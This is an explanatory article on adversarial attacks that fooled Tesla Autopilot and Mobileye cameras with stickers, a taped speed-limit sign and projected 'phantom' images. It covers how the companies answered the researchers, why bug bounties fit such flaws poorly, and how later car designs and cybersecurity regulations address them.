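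CyberScoop described the stickers and the wipers and then reported that Tesla had fixed the "primary" flaw, which a reader could mistakenly take to mean the one involving the stickers. In its subheading, The Register credited Musk with fixing the bugs, but it reported in the article that it was unclear whether Tesla had fully fixed the lane and wiper flaws.

The lab and Tesla also seem to disagree about the order of events, probably because they are describing different reports. The lab wrote that Tesla fixed the flaw behind the attack on the Autopilot computer immediately after hearing about it, while Tesla said that its updates came first. The lab told Tesla about the remote intrusion in 2018 and presented it at a security conference that August. The gamepad research used the same kind of access on an old software version, and Tesla may have received that research only after blocking the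 access.

Tesla said in its third reply that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research. This is somewhat reassuring about the intrusion, since a break-in may leave traces on the car's computer. But a car misled by stickers would record only that it had followed a lane line, so Tesla might not recognise such a case.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was friendlier than the company's official replies, writing on Twitter on 1 April 2019, "Solid work by Keen, as usual." According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla praised the time and skill involved but told the lab that the report was not eligible for an award under Tesla's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Yet the spokesperson told The Register that Tesla had set up the programme in 2014 to get "this exact type of feedback".

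### No plans for the taped sign

McAfee told Tesla about the taped speed-limit sign on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October. Its policy was to give companies 90 days before publishing. It published on 19 February 2020, 145 days after telling Tesla and 139 days after telling Mobileye. Both companies showed interest and thanked the researchers, but neither mentioned any current plans to address the problem on the existing platform. Mobileye said that more recent versions of its camera handled such cases.

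MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that Tesla told McAfee it would not fix the issue in that generation of hardware. McAfee, which received the answer, describes it less firmly and leaves open the possibility that Tesla will change its mind. No fix for these cars is known.

Tesla did not answer e-mails from Beene or a request from MIT Technology Review. Mobileye replied that the tape was not an attack and that autonomous vehicles would have other technology, such as maps, to back up the camera. The second point was about future vehicles, although the question was about cars already on sale. The 2016 Tesla had adopted 85 mph from a camera reading, with no correction from map data.

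The age of the hardware only partly explains the inaction. Povolny told MIT Technology Review that owners could not upgrade these cars to newer hardware, and Electrek thought the flaw harder to fix than earlier Tesla vulnerabilities because it required better image recognition. But after the Mobileye chip misread the sign, Tesla's cruise control also had to accept the misread speed. Tesla could have changed that second step without a better camera, for instance by having the car ask the driver to confirm any new speed far above the current one.

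Mobileye and Tesla were each responsible for one of the two steps, and they had stopped working together more than three years earlier. Mobileye could say that it had only supplied a reading, and Tesla could say that the reading was Mobileye's. Electrek guessed that Tesla was in no hurry because the problem affected only the first generation of Autopilot.

Other carmakers had bought the same chip. Stumpf estimated that up to 5.7 million vehicles had an EyeQ3, by subtracting the 3 million vehicles that Mobileye had equipped by 2014 from the 8.7 million chips shipped by 2018. That is probably much too low, because if the 2018 total were right, Mobileye would have needed to equip about 31 million more vehicles in roughly two years to reach McAfee's figure of 40 million. The number of owners who might have wanted a fix is therefore unknown.

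### Two definitions that exclude most attacks

According to Threatpost, Ben Nassi's group wrote to both companies through their bug-bounty programmes from early May to October 2019. Tesla replied that it could not comment on how a car behaves after "manual modifications to the internal configuration". That objection applied only to the demonstration with the experimental stop-sign function. Tesla's reply is known only through the researchers, who may have left out something Tesla said about the other tests.

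Threatpost also took Mobileye's reply from the researchers. By their account, Mobileye said there was no exploit, vulnerability or flaw, because the system had seen an image of a street sign and that was good enough. Almost the same words appear in an Ars Technica article that Ben-Gurion University reposted, where they are the journalist's summary of a conference call with senior Mobileye executives. That article was published by 6 July 2019, when Boing Boing's *Autonomous vehicles fooled by drones that project too-quick-for-humans road-signs* (2019) quoted it. The wording is therefore probably the journalist's, not Mobileye's. Mobileye's position is still better supported than Tesla's, because someone outside the research group heard it.

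On that call Mobileye limited "spoofing" to inputs that a human would not be expected to recognise as an attack. A speed limit projected onto a building fell outside the definition because a person can see it is a projection. Seven months later Mobileye said that McAfee's tape was not an adversarial attack because the altered sign could confuse a human eye.

The two positions are compatible, but together they exclude a lot. To count as an attack, an altered sign would have to look innocent to people, and they would also have to read it correctly. Graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign might qualify, but the projected sign fails the first condition and, in Mobileye's view, the taped sign fails the second. Neither definition reduces the risk to a driver who is shown the wrong speed limit.

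The executives also maintained that this level of image recognition would be enough for semi-autonomous cars, with other inputs, such as GPS, limiting the effect of false images. The journalist doubted this and suggested that an attacker's drone could carry both the projector and equipment for faking satellite signals. That would take much more skill than projecting a picture. Still, a GPS check would have caught the false 90 km/h sign only if the unit also had a map showing the speed limit on that street.

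Both companies then stopped commenting to the press about phantoms. Tesla gave Ars Technica no on-the-record comment in January 2020, and neither company answered Threatpost before it published, or Wired that October. Tesla did reply to the researchers by email that month about the billboard test. According to the Wired article, which Cyber@BGU reposted, Tesla said Autopilot is only for a "fully attentive driver" who has their hands on the wheel and is ready to take over.

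This was standard text, as Ars Technica had quoted nearly the same sentence from Tesla's press kit nine months earlier. The part of Tesla's reply that Wired printed did not mention billboards or stop signs. It also did not repeat Tesla's complaint about a modified car, which is consistent with the researchers having used a function that customers had by then. Mirsky answered that people do not give the road their full attention while using Autopilot, so the threat needed a remedy regardless of Tesla's warnings.

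### Why a bug bounty has little room for a misread sign

*Cracking my windshield and earning $10,000 on the Tesla Bug Bounty Program* (Curry, 2019) describes the kind of flaw that a bug bounty programme handles well. Curry set his Model 3's nickname to a piece of code, which later ran on an internal page that Tesla's staff used. The flaw had a definite location, anyone could check whether it was still there, and Tesla could remove it by treating the nickname as plain text.

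A misread sign has none of these properties. The tape worked in 58% of McAfee's tests, so a company that tried it twice might see nothing wrong. The error comes from millions of numbers in a trained network, not from one faulty line of code. Tesla or Mobileye could retrain the network on taped signs, but the new version might read other signs less well, and it would still make mistakes on alterations that nobody had thought to include. Tests could show that the flaw had become rarer, but not that it was gone.

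Security programmes also look for a boundary that the attacker has crossed, such as a password or a restriction on who may run code. Someone who puts tape on a sign crosses no such boundary in the car, because the camera is supposed to capture whatever is in front of it. Experts likewise told FreightWaves, in *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, that the sticker attack fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles.

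The researchers agreed with the companies on this point. Nassi and colleagues wrote on their project website that phantoms are "definitely not bugs" and that no programmer can patch them by adding an "if" statement. They concluded that the detection models had a fundamental flaw, because nobody had trained them to tell real objects from fake ones. Mobileye, by contrast, concluded that nothing needed fixing. The researchers have the better case, since they tried to add the missing ability with their own filter, though its error rate on real roads is unknown.

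When a finding doesn't count as a vulnerability, the public also doesn't get the usual record of a fix. Tesla fixed the flaw in the Autopilot computer in a numbered release, and anyone can find out whether a car has it. There is no such record for the stickers, the rain picture or the phantoms. If a later update happened to stop one of these attacks from working, Tesla had no reason to say so.

Mobileye asks researchers to report vulnerabilities to its security team and does not allow them to disclose any publicly. McAfee and Nassi's group published their attacks, but the policy is undated and may be newer than their work. Researchers who tested production cars more recently agreed to keep the results anonymous, so they did not name the cars or report the makers' responses.

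### What changed in Tesla's cars

In April 2020, about six months after the 2019 correspondence with Nassi's group ended, Tesla released a feature to customers that let cars with the HW3 computer and the Full Self-Driving package slow and stop for traffic lights and stop signs. At first, the driver had to confirm before the car would continue. Tesla presented the feature as a step towards self-driving and did not connect it with the phantom research.

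The release made the cars more vulnerable to phantoms. A projected stop sign, which previously had no effect on an ordinary Tesla, could now stop one. The researchers published their billboard test on an HW3 car six months later, and this function is the most likely reason the car reacted.

In the late summer of 2020 Tesla also began using its own cameras to read speed-limit signs on local roads. McAfee had observed in February that the newest Teslas did not seem to read signs, but this was out of date within about half a year. Tesla's software has nothing in common with the EyeQ3's, so McAfee's result is little evidence of whether tape would fool it, and no one has published a test of this.

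Tesla later began building cars without the radar and twelve ultrasonic sensors that its press kit, quoted by Ars Technica in January 2020, had listed as an additional layer of safety. It dropped radar from the Model 3 and Model Y for North America in May 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022. Later in 2022 it began leaving out the ultrasonic sensors as well. Musk argued that cameras are more precise than radar when the two disagree, so it is better to improve the cameras.

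His reasoning resembles the policy that Nassi's group had inferred from the car's behaviour, in which the camera's detection takes precedence when the radar detects nothing. Tesla did not link the decision to phantoms. It may have little effect on them, since the HW2.5 and HW3 test cars had radar and reacted anyway, but it means Tesla can no longer program these cars to use radar to check whether the car ahead is solid.

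Tesla has since tried to get depth from its cameras. In 2022 it described a network that uses several video feeds to estimate which parts of the space around the car are solid. Such a network could reject a flat image of a pedestrian on the road, as the depth network in GhostBusters was meant to. It is not publicly known whether Tesla uses its network to overrule pedestrian detections.

Tesla's largest change came in early 2024, when version 12 of Full Self-Driving replaced most of the hand-written driving rules with a network trained to turn video into driving commands. Keen Security Lab's stickers worked on the older design because one program reported a lane line and another steered by it. An end-to-end system doesn't steer by a separate list of lane lines. A network trained on human driving may also have learned that people don't turn into oncoming lanes or drive 85 mph in a town, even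 when a marking or sign indicates that they should.

That is a reason to expect the stickers and the tape to work less well, but no one has published a repeat of the 2019 and 2020 attacks on Tesla's end-to-end system. End-to-end networks are still vulnerable to misleading images, and their makers have fewer places to add a fixed rule, such as one against crossing a centre line. Tesla advertised the change as better driving, not as protection from attackers.

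### What changed at Mobileye

Mobileye said that its newer cameras handle the taped sign, which is the closest either company came to reporting an improvement against a specific attack. McAfee's brief trial of a 2020 car supported this, and McAfee credited Mobileye with embracing researchers' work. That is a doubtful explanation for the improvement, because Mobileye introduced the EyeQ4, the successor to the EyeQ3, in about 2018, according to Stumpf, and McAfee did not report the tape attack until October 2019. The newer camera was probably better because Mobileye had improved its sign reading in general.

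Mobileye builds crowd-sourced maps from road data collected by cars with its cameras, and these maps are more directly relevant to the tape attack. Mobileye itself connected the two in a February 2020 statement reported by CDRinfo, but only for autonomous vehicles.

For driver assistance, by contrast, Mobileye later launched a speed-limit system that it promoted as the first to work purely from the camera, with no third-party map or extra hardware. The system was designed for new European Union rules that require cars to help drivers keep to the limit. According to Mobileye, six laboratories in five European countries confirmed that it meets or exceeds the EU's standards. Passing those tests is good evidence that the system reads genuine signs well, but not that it would avoid being fooled by altered ones.

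A misreading has limited effects, though, because the system can only alert the driver or slow the car. If it read a 35 sign as 85, it would not alert the driver, and the car would not speed up as a result. A false low limit is a greater nuisance, because the system might slow a car on a fast road. The EU rules also require Mobileye to keep the system able to recognise new signs for 14 years, a kind of support that owners of EyeQ3 cars did not get for the taped sign. The requirement covers new signs, not attacks, but it means Mobileye will be able to send better recognition to old cars.

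*Researchers fool an old Tesla into misreading a speed limit sign* (brad, 2020), a blog post about the McAfee test, proposed a remedy for maps that lag behind roadworks. Road workers would log each new sign with a phone app, and the sign would have no legal force until they did. Cars could then ignore any sign missing from the log. This would defeat both tape and projected signs, but it would require a change in the law and the cooperation of every road authority.

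### Do the cybersecurity rules cover a misleading sign?

The main binding rule is UN Regulation No. 155, which a UN forum for vehicle standards adopted in June 2020. The European Union has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to every new vehicle since July 2024. To get approval to sell a vehicle, a carmaker must run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, protect the vehicle against them, and keep watching for attacks after the sale.

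Whether a taped sign counts as a cyber threat is open to interpretation. The regulation defines cybersecurity as the protection of vehicles from cyber threats to their electrical or electronic components, and tape on a sign does not affect any component. Its annex lists threats that every carmaker must consider, most of which involve networks, software updates, stored data or falsified messages, including fake satellite signals. One entry covers interference with sensors. That clearly includes blinding a camera with a laser, and a regulator could read it broadly enough to cover a projected pedestrian, but the annex does not mention altered signs, road markings or images.

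Carmakers must also consider any other relevant risk, so an approval authority could ask what a company has done about phantoms. But the regulation sets no test or acceptable error rate, so the authority would have little to judge the answer by. The regulation also does not apply retroactively to cars like the 2016 Teslas, or in the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles.

The American guidance is clearer but has less force because it is voluntary. In the 2022 edition of its *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles*, NHTSA asks manufacturers to consider the risk that someone will manipulate what a car's sensors pick up. Its examples include modified road signs, blinded cameras, and inputs that cause false positives in machine-learning systems. The first describes McAfee's tape and the last describes phantoms quite well. The guidance does not specify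 how good a defence has to be.

NHTSA can also order a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, whatever the cause. That power covers a car that brakes for phantoms, but the agency would have to use incidents on the road to show the risk, and nobody has documented a malicious attack there.

Lawmakers could also regulate the attacker. In the Ars Technica article of January 2020, the writer proposed treating projectors and drones much as legislators treated laser pointers after the pointers became cheap, and banning the spoofing of vehicle sensors before cars become driverless. Many places already outlaw tampering with road signs, but briefly projecting an image onto a road may not be an offence. A ban would let police charge attackers they could identify.
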